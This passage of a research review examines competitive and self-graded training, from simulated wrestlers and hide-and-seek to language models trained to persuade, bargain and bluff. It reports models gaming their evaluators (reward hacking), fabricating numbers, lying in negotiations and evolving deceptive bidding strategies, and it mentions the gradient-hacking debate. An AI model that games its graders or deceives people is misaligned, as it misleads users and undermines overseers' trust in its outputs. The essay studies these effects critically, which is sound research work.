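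The feedback can also weaken itself by making the responses more alike. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the preferred and rejected responses grew more similar as self-rewarding training went on, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. An outside model gave the scores, so a change in the judge doesn't explain the shrinkage. As in the lek paradox, consistent choice had removed the differences that made choosing worthwhile. The proposed remedy is to take the rejected responses from the original model, which keeps them distinct from the preferred ones.

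Self-grading can also lead to the more familiar problem of reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reasoning accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong answers that its evaluator accepted. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

A fixed judge can fail. In *Cooper* (2025), a model trained against an unchanging reward model fell from 58% to below 52% on a mathematics test as its reward rose to nearly the maximum. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside it, accuracy kept improving and ended at about 58%. But the benefit depends on what drives the judge's updates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating judges during training but warns that a judge and a model that adapt only to each other can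 settle on shared shortcuts.

Writers on AI alignment forums have debated whether Fisher's runaway resembles gradient hacking, in which a hypothetical model with its own goal behaves in ways that make training preserve that goal. In both cases, selection produces something that then steers further selection, possibly away from the original target. The main argument against the comparison is that no animal in a runaway is trying to protect its preference. Evolution favors whatever small change improves reproductive success at the time, even though the accumulated changes can harm the population. Lande's equations support this argument, since they produce a runaway without any foresight. A self-grading model's scores and habits could also reinforce each other without foresight, so finding such a runaway would not be evidence that the model was scheming.

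### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the judge change under controlled conditions. The system searches through versions of AI agents by editing their code and instructions. Each version contains performers, such as a writer of scientific papers, and judges, such as a reviewer. The search runs in stages, and a single frozen judge scores all the performers within a stage. Between stages, a new judge can replace the old one only if it scores better on a fixed set of trusted examples, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old judge.

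Letting the reviewer change along with the writer may be worth the trouble. When the reviewer never changed, the writer ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted, though that reviewer was right about only 78% of the trusted examples. With the full method, the final reviewer was right about 95% of them.

In the main experiment, four automated reviewers accepted an average of 21.8% of papers from a writer developed with a frozen judge, and 38.8% from one developed with changing judges, with about the same search resources. All four reviewers, including two from earlier projects, accepted more of the second writer's papers, so that writer had not just adapted to its own judge. It is less clear whether the papers were better, because no human experts assessed them and one of the edits that led to the best writer raised its target length.

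Iacob and colleagues also measured self-preference, meaning a bias towards AI-written work. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the best earlier reviewer. This reward moves the judge away from the performers' current habits, the reverse of a runaway. It also penalises the reviewer for accepting any AI-written paper that the previous reviewer accepted, even a good one.

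The coding results need some caution. An agent developed with a changing code reviewer solved 82.1% of 28 held-out tasks, against 75.0% for one developed without it, a difference of only two tasks. It is also unclear how much the reviewer contributed to that difference. Every reviewer before the last approved nearly all the code it saw, including code that failed its tests, and the search had produced the winning agent before the last reviewer took over. Most of the successful edits in that search changed code shared by the programmer and reviewer, which may explain more of the gain than the reviewer's verdicts do.

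In writing mathematical proofs, the best agent from the changing-judge search averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the agent, the averages were 4.03 for the agent and 4.08 for the human-designed system. The agent also earned full marks less often, on 48.3% of gradings against 55.0%.

Writers and reviewers in this system share a workspace, and the search copies them together, so a reviewer's preferences could in principle spread along with the writing that satisfies them, as in Fisher's process. Selecting judges directly for accuracy on trusted examples works against this, much as an ornament can be limited in the biological models when being choosy lowers a female's fitness. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that weak or biased examples would let the judges drift, while good ones keep judges accurate but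 limit them to what the examples can teach. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, calls it preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far the method can go.

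## What agents trained in simulated contests learned and what it was worth elsewhere

A game with fixed rules has no judge whose taste can drift, but the opponents keep changing. Leibo and colleagues argue that these changes create an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that drives learning. When one agent changes its strategy, the best reply changes too, so an opponent that was doing well has something new to learn. The opponent then tries unfamiliar behaviour simply because its old behaviour earns less, and whatever it settles on becomes a challenge for the first agent.

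This argument doesn't require the lessons to be useful outside the contest. Leibo and colleagues mention a theory that human intelligence grew because people had to outmanoeuvre one another for social rank, until anatomy kept brains from getting any bigger. If so, the extra intelligence was positional in the competition for rank, because rivals got cleverer too, but people could also use it to make tools.

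Agents that forget old strategies can end up cycling through them, but Leibo and colleagues point out that forgetting is not always harmful. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered opening patterns that human experts use and later dropped some for new variations.

### Wrestlers in the wind

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies to play four two-player games. In the sumo game, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner scored 1,000 and the loser −1,000. In a draw, both scored −1,000.

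The agents learned by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents. At first they also earned a reward at every step for basics such as staying upright near the centre of the ring, because an agent that can't stand will almost never win by chance. This extra reward faded to zero over about the first 10–15% of training.

The humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. One learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. According to Quartz's *When AI learns to sumo wrestle*, the researchers did not know whether the agent had predicted that this would work or had found it by accident.

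To test whether anything the agents had learned was useful without an opponent, Bansal and colleagues put a humanoid wrestler alone in the ring and hit it with gusts of wind, which it had not faced in training. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk on its own. Each trial lasted at most 500 steps, with a gust every 50 steps.

| Force of the gusts | Average steps before the wrestler fell | Average steps before the walker fell |
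|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

The wrestler's balance was clearly useful outside the contest, but its advantage was smaller than OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* suggests when it states that the walkers "would fall over immediately". Even in the strongest wind, the walkers lasted about 45 steps after the first gust. The comparison also favoured the wrestler, because it only had to stand, whereas the walker was walking when the gusts hit. Early in training, the wrestler had also been rewarded for standing. An agent trained alone to withstand random shoves would have been a better comparison, because it would have shown how much the opponent contributed.

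After very long training, agents became good at beating their own training opponents but did badly against opponents from separate runs. Bansal and colleagues responded by training three policies together, so that each faced the other two as well as past versions. For humanoids, the best policy from such a group did much better than the best one trained by itself. Group training made little difference for the four-legged bodies, possibly because they fought in much the same way in every run.

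The choice of past opponents also affected how often agents won. In a tournament between training schemes, humanoids that had always faced the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their games, while those that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%.

Bansal and colleagues did not report how much energy the wrestlers used. The early reward penalized strong motor commands and hard impacts, but this penalty faded along with the rest of that reward, after which a wrestler could use its motors at full strength without losing points. The researchers could have measured waste in the wind test by comparing the two humanoids' motor effort for each step they stayed upright.

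### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) studied a much longer arms race in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock an object in place, and only their own team could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, hiders gained 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if any was visible, while seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no reward or penalty for moving objects.

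All the agents used a single policy, which learned by self-play and went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders locked boxes together into shelters.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. Within 10 million more, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers used a locked ramp to get on top of a box and then rode the box to the shelter. The simulation allowed an agent to push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.
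6. Hiders locked every box before building a shelter.

By the last stage, the hiders had to do much more work to make a safe shelter than in the second stage. Their score still kept falling after they discovered the final defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. The extra work used up preparation time but never lowered the score directly.

Baker and colleagues then tested the agents on five tasks without opponents, using the same kinds of objects. They reset the final layers of the hide-and-seek network and trained it further on each task, except in the counting task, where they kept the policy fixed and trained only a new output. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and another that had first learned to seek out situations it had rarely seen, a common way to encourage exploration.

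| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison networks |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the random start, but slightly slower to learn |
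| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploration network |

The shelter result is the most surprising, since hiders had built shelters in many millions of games. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on the lock-and-return task rose at every stage and ended 20% higher. The agents counted very well at the first stage, better than any comparison network, but later lost the ability. In the two building tasks, a first-stage agent, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. The long contest over boxes and ramps therefore improved the agents' memory but did not measurably improve their building.

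The building skills may still have been useful outside the original game. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were so entangled with the rest of the network that further training could not easily reuse them. On this view, the tasks where transfer succeeded relied on what the network had learned to notice and remember, while the others required it to reuse whole skills. A failed transfer test can therefore mean either that a trait is useless without rivals or that the training method could not reuse it.

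Two variants of the game show how the reward affects what agents do with the same abilities. In one, hiders could eat food in the middle of the area when the seekers couldn't see them, and they learned to build forts around it. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders built forts, levelled off when the seekers used ramps, and rose again once the hiders could defend against ramps. The forts protected something of value, but without seekers the hiders could have eaten the food without building anything.

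In the other variant, seekers gained 3 points for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. During the preparation period, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. The hiders gained nothing from the food themselves, so their only incentive was to obstruct the seekers.

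### Fighting over apples

Agents can learn to disable rivals even when they earn nothing for it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) placed two agents in a game called Gathering. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back some time after an agent picked it. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a while, but neither firing nor hitting earned points. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward over 40 million steps.

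The agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly. They fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that removing the rival gave an agent time alone with the apples. When learning changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

The researchers then matched peaceful agents, trained where apples were plentiful, against aggressive ones trained where they were scarce. Some versions of the game were social dilemmas, in which two aggressive agents each collect less than two peaceful ones even though each has a reason to be aggressive. Most of these were prisoner's dilemmas, so an agent collected more apples by being aggressive, whatever the other agent did. Two aggressive agents took turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time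 alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any.

Aggression in these versions has the main features of a positional trait, but how much it wastes is unknown. Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired and used total rewards to classify the games, but they give no figure for the gathering time or apples lost. Researchers still use the game, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) states that aggression in Gathering "wastes time and reduces total welfare", though this is part of its description of the game rather than a measurement.

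Under the rules in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps. Each removal takes at least 2 steps from the attacker and 25 from the victim. If, hypothetically, two agents each removed the other 10 times, they would lose at least 540 of their combined 2,000 steps to fighting, or 27%. They would probably lose a smaller share of the apples, because the remaining agent could pick some that its rival would have taken.

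Leibo and colleagues also found that agents with larger networks were more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards also fought more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In a second game, where two hunters received more reward for catching prey together, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability can therefore help agents learn aggression where the game rewards it, but does not by itself make them aggressive.

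### AlphaStar's exploiters

Overfitting to an opponent is usually a fault, but DeepMind used it deliberately in AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained by reinforcement learning in a league of 12 agents. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

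Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained to beat every player in the league. Three "main exploiters" trained to beat the main agents. Once a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or reached its time limit, the program saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point to look for another weakness. The other six, called league exploiters, searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

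The main agents learned from these attacks because the saved copies stayed in the league. Half of a main agent's games were against past players, and it faced the hardest ones most often. Another 15% were against strong past exploiters and opponents it had forgotten how to beat, if there were any. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to become strong all-round players.

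Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters' contribution in a simplified setup with one map and one race. Main agents trained without exploiters had an Elo rating of 1,540 against a separate set of test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the Elo formula, the 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the agents trained without exploiters. A measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

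The exploiters' strategies were often fragile, and the main exploiters did worse as training went on and the main agents became more robust. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, and each agent had the same amount of hardware, so about three-quarters of the training hardware went to agents that nobody intended to use. Training the exploiters made the main agents better against opponents they had not met, so the hardware was not simply wasted.

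AlphaStar's finished agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is still a relative score. They played under anonymous accounts, so the result does not show how they would do against people who could study them for weaknesses. Garisto (2019) quotes Dave Churchill, an AI researcher outside the project, who thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. Vinyals and colleagues report no test of whether it learned anything useful outside StarCraft.

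Speed is likely a positional trait in StarCraft, where giving orders faster than an opponent is an advantage. AlphaStar's reward did not penalise extra actions, but its developers limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds to keep matches fair to humans. Raising the limit made the agents weaker, possibly because they spent more of their training on controlling individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

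### Drones and cars since 2025

More recent work has tested competitive training outside games, with better comparisons. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones for winning races. The drones learned to fly at their physical limits and to overtake and block, much as the imaginary racing cars learned both cornering and blocking.

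These drones outperformed others trained alone with a reward for progress along the course, especially when there were obstacles. They also transferred more reliably from simulation to real flight, although both methods used the same simulator and hardware, and they coped to some extent with unfamiliar opponents. This is stronger evidence than the wind test that competition can teach a useful skill. But a drone flying alone benefits from speed and not from blocking, and a comparison of whole policies can't show how much each contributed to the results.

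Self-play has also become a common way to train driving programs. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares a model trained in traffic made up of copies of itself with one trained as the only learner on the road. The self-play model scored 3.1 points higher on a separate benchmark, partly because every car in its simulation supplied training data. Ordinary driving is also not a contest, because one car can reach its destination without keeping another from its own. The result is therefore better evidence for training agents together than for making them compete.

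Agents trained against copies of themselves can also learn to expect too much cooperation from others. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. In the researchers' test scenarios, they almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. But they ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also did worse on standard benchmarks than Gigaflow, an earlier system that *TerraZero* (2026) calls the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play for driving.

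*SPACeR* (2025) warns that driving agents trained through self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. This need not happen in every setting. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report in *Capture the Flag* that their agents cooperated successfully with human teammates.

### Which behaviours were positional

The table applies the three tests of a positional trait to the main behaviours.

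| Behaviour | Does it pay only by outdoing rivals? | What does it use up? | What is it worth without rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestlers' balance | No | Motor effort, not measured | Useful in wind |
| Drones' fast flight | No | Energy | Useful on real drones |
| Hide-and-seek agents' memory | No | Training time | Slightly useful in two tasks |
| Hiders' shelter building | It pays only against seekers | Training and preparation time | No benefit found |
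| Disabling a rival in Gathering | Yes, in the prisoner's dilemma versions | Gathering time, not measured | Useless, as there is nobody to hit |
| Wrestlers' feints | They pay only against an opponent | Motor effort, not measured | Never tested |
| AlphaStar exploiters' strategies | They pay only against certain opponents | Three-quarters of the league's hardware | Never tested outside StarCraft |

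Only the fighting in Gathering passes all three tests, and even there the amount of waste is unknown. Shelter building is a weaker case because hiders and seekers have different roles, so equal amounts of the same trait can't cancel out between them. The exploiters' strategies are closer to overfitting.

The four experiments from 2017 to 2019 show which skills carried over, but not how much agents wasted by competing, because none of them measured the resources that agents used per unit of useful output.

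### What predicts the outcome

Skills seem most likely to carry over when the new task calls for the same responses as the contest. A gust of wind and a shove from a wrestler both require quick corrections to balance. A similar purpose is a less reliable guide. The hide-and-seek agents had no advantage at building a shelter around a cylinder, even though the task looks much like building one around a hider.

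Scarcity predicts whether agents will turn against each other. In Gathering, when apples grew back faster than an agent could pick them, the agent gained nothing by removing a rival, and even the agents that gave most weight to later rewards did not learn to fight. In hide-and-seek and StarCraft, rewards are always scarce because one side can do well only at the other's expense.

The contest model predicts that it should also matter whether effort lowers the score. In Gathering, firing lowers the score only indirectly, by using a step the agent could have used to reach an apple. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also describes Cleanup, a game in which an agent that fires a penalty beam loses 1 point and its target loses 50. If each shot in Gathering took 1 point from the attacker, an agent would lose at least 2 points removing a rival and would gain overall only if the time alone brought it more than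 two extra apples. Losing these points would discourage some fights, but not those where apples are very scarce and a rival stays away for a long time.

Bansal and colleagues came closest to testing a direct penalty for effort. They trained some agents with the early reward, which included such a penalty, throughout training instead of letting it fade. In sumo, these agents learned little more than to stand and move towards the centre, and they usually lost to agents whose penalty had faded. The early reward also encouraged standing and staying near the centre, so the penalty may not explain their passivity. Either way, a developer who kept whichever agent won more often would have discarded the agents still penalised for effort.

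## Language models trained or told to beat rivals

A simulated wrestler wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring, regardless of what an audience thinks. Language models often compete to write the text an audience prefers, such as the advert a customer chooses over a rival's. A text can win this way by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to beat rivals. Each has 8 billion parameters. They use the title to mean competitive success that makes a model less honest or less safe. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates, and social media posts about news articles, and were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

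For each of 1,024 training items per task, a model wrote two versions and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, each with its own short biography. The first training method fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other. The second also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

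### Winning more and inventing more

El and Zou report the gains as excess win rates, the percentage points above the 50% that two equal models would each get. After the second kind of training, Qwen won 57.5% of its social media comparisons with its untrained version, a gain of 7.5 points. In sales it gained only 0.5 points, while Llama gained 5.9.

They then had GPT-4o check for harmful content in messages on 1,024 new items per task. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before training and after training with the second method.

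| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
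| Unsupported numbers in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The biggest relative increase, 188.6%, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row, or from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's rate in the same row fell by 28.9%, although Llama also won more often after training. El and Zou call unsupported numbers disinformation, but the check only detects figures that are missing from the source. It would flag a correct figure the model remembered and miss a false claim without numbers.

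The abstract of El and Zou's paper makes the link between winning and harm look closer than it is, because it pairs results from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with the first method and the marketing figure from Llama trained with the second. The run with the sales gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language, but that Qwen run gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures come from a single run. The paper's ICML 2026 listing repeats all these pairings.

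El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of a biography. With the second method, the average gain in win rate was larger than before in all three tasks, but the harms were less consistent. Counting both models and both methods, the share of flagged outputs rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, against 18 of 20 with the first audience. Populist language increased every time, while encouragement of unsafe acts fell in three cases out of four.

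### If every seller trained

El and Zou measured these gains against a model without this training, so the trained model was like the first tree to grow taller. If its rival had the same training, the two would be equally persuasive and each would win half the comparisons, but Qwen would still put unsupported numbers in nearly 5% of its posts.

This is an inference, because El and Zou did not match a trained model against its equal. They did match the two training methods against each other, and the results are consistent with the inference. Averaged over the two models, the second method's advantage was 3.2 to 5.0 points against an untrained rival, depending on the task, but only 0.2 to 1.6 points against a rival trained with the first method. The simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, so better pitches could only move sales from one seller to the other.

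Misrepresentation still doesn't fit the definition of a positional trait well. A tree uses its own resources to grow its trunk, whereas a false pitch mostly harms customers. A seller with no rivals might also profit from a false claim by persuading people who would otherwise buy nothing, though the simulated customers had to buy something.

Some of the misrepresentation brought almost no advantage. With the first method, the number of Qwen's sales pitches that GPT-4o flagged rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 15, but Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 points. The increase in flagged pitches may have been a side effect of training, like the habit of agreeing with suggestions in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. It may also be partly chance. El and Zou ran the check three times for each model, which shows how much the checker's verdicts vary but not how much the results would vary between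 training runs.

The larger gap in the design is the lack of a model trained without competition, such as one trained on pitches that the same audience had rated one at a time. If that model had fabricated just as much, the cause would be training to persuade rather than competition. The study also didn't test whether real people would buy, vote or click. Simulated customers judged the pitches by their wording, and El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

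### Training one bargainer or both

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used a different kind of contest to compare training one side with training both. A buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers over several rounds. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 between their limits is the surplus they divide. If they don't agree on a price, both get nothing.

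The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, using its share of the surplus as the reward. When only the buyer trained, the average price fell by about 45% of the surplus under the conditions it had trained in. When only the seller trained, the price rose by 35% or 47%, depending on the learning algorithm. In the second case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. The trained side also became less honest. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and the score fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

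When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it reached fewer deals than the untrained model and lost up to 14% of the total surplus. Every completed deal divides the whole surplus, so all the loss came from failed negotiations. The deals also tended to favour sellers. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus and the buyer lost 22%, so a model that played both roles equally often would be worse off.

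This is more direct evidence of positional waste than El and Zou provide, since the trait helped against an untrained opponent and did harm when both sides had it. The trait was probably hard bargaining more than dishonesty. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the jointly trained model's messages stayed as bland as before while its offers moved past the other side's limit. In separate tests of five models without this training, the better-informed side regularly made misleading claims and still got the smaller share.

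Each agent was rewarded for its own profit, so the waste did not depend on relative scoring either. This is consistent with contest theory, in which self-interested players in a Tullock contest also use up part of the prize's value competing for it. The training result comes from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A model that could reason about the risk of losing a deal might have bargained less rigidly.

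Lying may help a negotiator slightly if it lies more than its opponent. *PieArena* (2026) analyses 3,270 completed deals between language models. A side that told one more lie per message than its opponent tended to get 3.2 percentage points more of the total value. The analysis uses the difference between the two sides' lie rates, so if the relationship holds, two equally dishonest negotiators would gain no advantage over each other. This is only a correlation, and the analysis excludes failed negotiations. The side with the better reputation also tended to get less, which suggests that an agent could gain from hard or dishonest bargaining in one deal but do worse in later ones if others remember.

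### Telling models to compete

A competitive prompt can change a model's behaviour without training, as it did in *The Hunger Game Debate*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on a task over several rounds, and each could read what the others had written. In the competitive version, the models were told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform.

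A language model rated each answer for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other participants and flattery, which together made up an over-competition score. The researchers also measured accuracy on search questions that had a correct answer. On open-ended tasks they measured factuality, or how well an answer's claims held up against web searches.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive prompt | Competitive prompt with fair judge |
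|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The models became much more combative on open-ended tasks than on search questions, which had correct answers. Their work got worse on all three tasks, though search accuracy dropped only slightly.

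The fair judge was another model that scored every answer and gave advice after each round. It reduced over-competition throughout and recovered some of the lost factuality on the open-ended tasks. But it halved accuracy on the search questions, and accuracy also fell in a group of ten models, from 0.23 to 0.10. The researchers suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search may require. A calmer discussion therefore doesn't reliably mean that a group is wasting less effort.

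It is also unclear whether boasting helped any model win. In another version, the models voted each round on which proposal was worst, and the results roughly matched the models' ranking on a public leaderboard, which suggests that the votes depended mostly on quality. If boasting didn't help models win, it was wasteful but not positional. Because the prompt combined competition with a threat of removal, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the change.

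### Self-play that improved reasoning

Training a model to beat itself at simple games can make it better at mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game, and rewarded them only for the result. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5% without practice on such questions. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

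The model's win rate stayed flat despite this progress. At three points during training, it won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. That model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the first model did. They conclude that it had found weaknesses in that one opponent. As with the imaginary racing cars, win rate was a poor measure of useful improvement.

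Liu and colleagues checked which of the model's habits had carried over from games to mathematics. Late in training, it worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematical solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematical problems call for it.

The gains depended on correcting for the advantage that one role has in many games, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Because a win can reflect the role rather than the play, Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average for that game and role. Without this correction, the reward still accurately recorded who won, but the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests dropped from 44% to 40%.

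Other models improved less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained extensively on reasoning gained 1.4. Part of the benefit may therefore come from practicing step-by-step reasoning, which a model can also do without a rival.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *GameSmith*. They had a large model play games against itself and trained smaller models to imitate its moves and reasoning. Training on the three games from *SPIRAL* raised one small model's average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 60.6%. Training it instead on the same amount of the large model's reasoning about ordinary problems, which had no opponent, raised the average to 60.8%.

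A more varied collection of 29 game families raised the average to 62.5%, and self-play on those games raised it to 64.9%. The benefit grew with the number of families, so variety may matter more than rivalry. However, the comparison with ordinary reasoning data covers only the imitation stage, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on non-competitive problems would have done as well as self-play.

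*Stratagem* (2026) gives a reason a few games may not be enough. A model that learns only from wins and losses can pick up rules of thumb, such as "King beats Queen", that help only in card games. The paper proposes reinforcing games more strongly when the model's reasoning in them would also apply to other problems.

### Does deception learned in contests carry over?

If competition can teach a general habit of reasoning, it might also teach a general habit of deceiving. The evidence so far is mixed.

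In *Evolving Deception*, agents improved by rewriting their own instructions after a bidding session, with no change to their weights. In a setting that neither permitted nor forbade deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the rewriting and 48% after it, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The researchers also tested strategies from one scenario in nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen agents with instructions to favour misleading tactics won every time. A Qwen agent with instructions to favour honesty won 67% of the time, and agents that had not revised their strategies won between 11% and 22%.

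These results show that deception carried over from one bidding contest to another. In every contest, a client played by GPT-4o chose the winner from the bidders' statements alone, so false claims had the same advantage each time. The comparison with honesty is also weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, Gemini and Kimi agents steered towards honesty made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, while agents without such guidance made about 3.7, though the honesty-steered agents made false claims in fewer of their turns.

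Researchers can use games with hidden roles to study deception and its detection separately. In a game such as Werewolf, most players try to identify a minority who conceal their roles. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on three of these games. They first trained it to imitate winning play by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning based on its wins and losses against Gemma 3 27B. The table gives its win rates in six games, including three it was not trained on.

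| Side it played | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma, the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | A new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden minority | Gemma, the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden minority | A new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Against a new opponent, the model kept almost all of its improvement on the majority side, which has to detect deception, but lost its improvement on the hidden side, which has to deceive. That loss looks like overfitting to Gemma, since a positional trait would normally help against new opponents too. He and colleagues also rated the model on 17 competitive games of several kinds. It improved at hidden-role games but did not change significantly at bluffing games.

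Training too long could undo some of the progress. In a repeat of the main run, the win rate on new games against Gemma rose from 39.7% to 51.4% after 60 training steps, then fell to 38.1% by step 180. He and colleagues found that long training often led to formulaic messages and rigid habits.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that whether a model won or lost was too sparse and noisy a signal to teach it these games reliably. Training did make models better at working out hidden roles from public discussion and predicting what other agents would do. In both experiments, the clearest improvement was in reading other players.

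### Training to win debates

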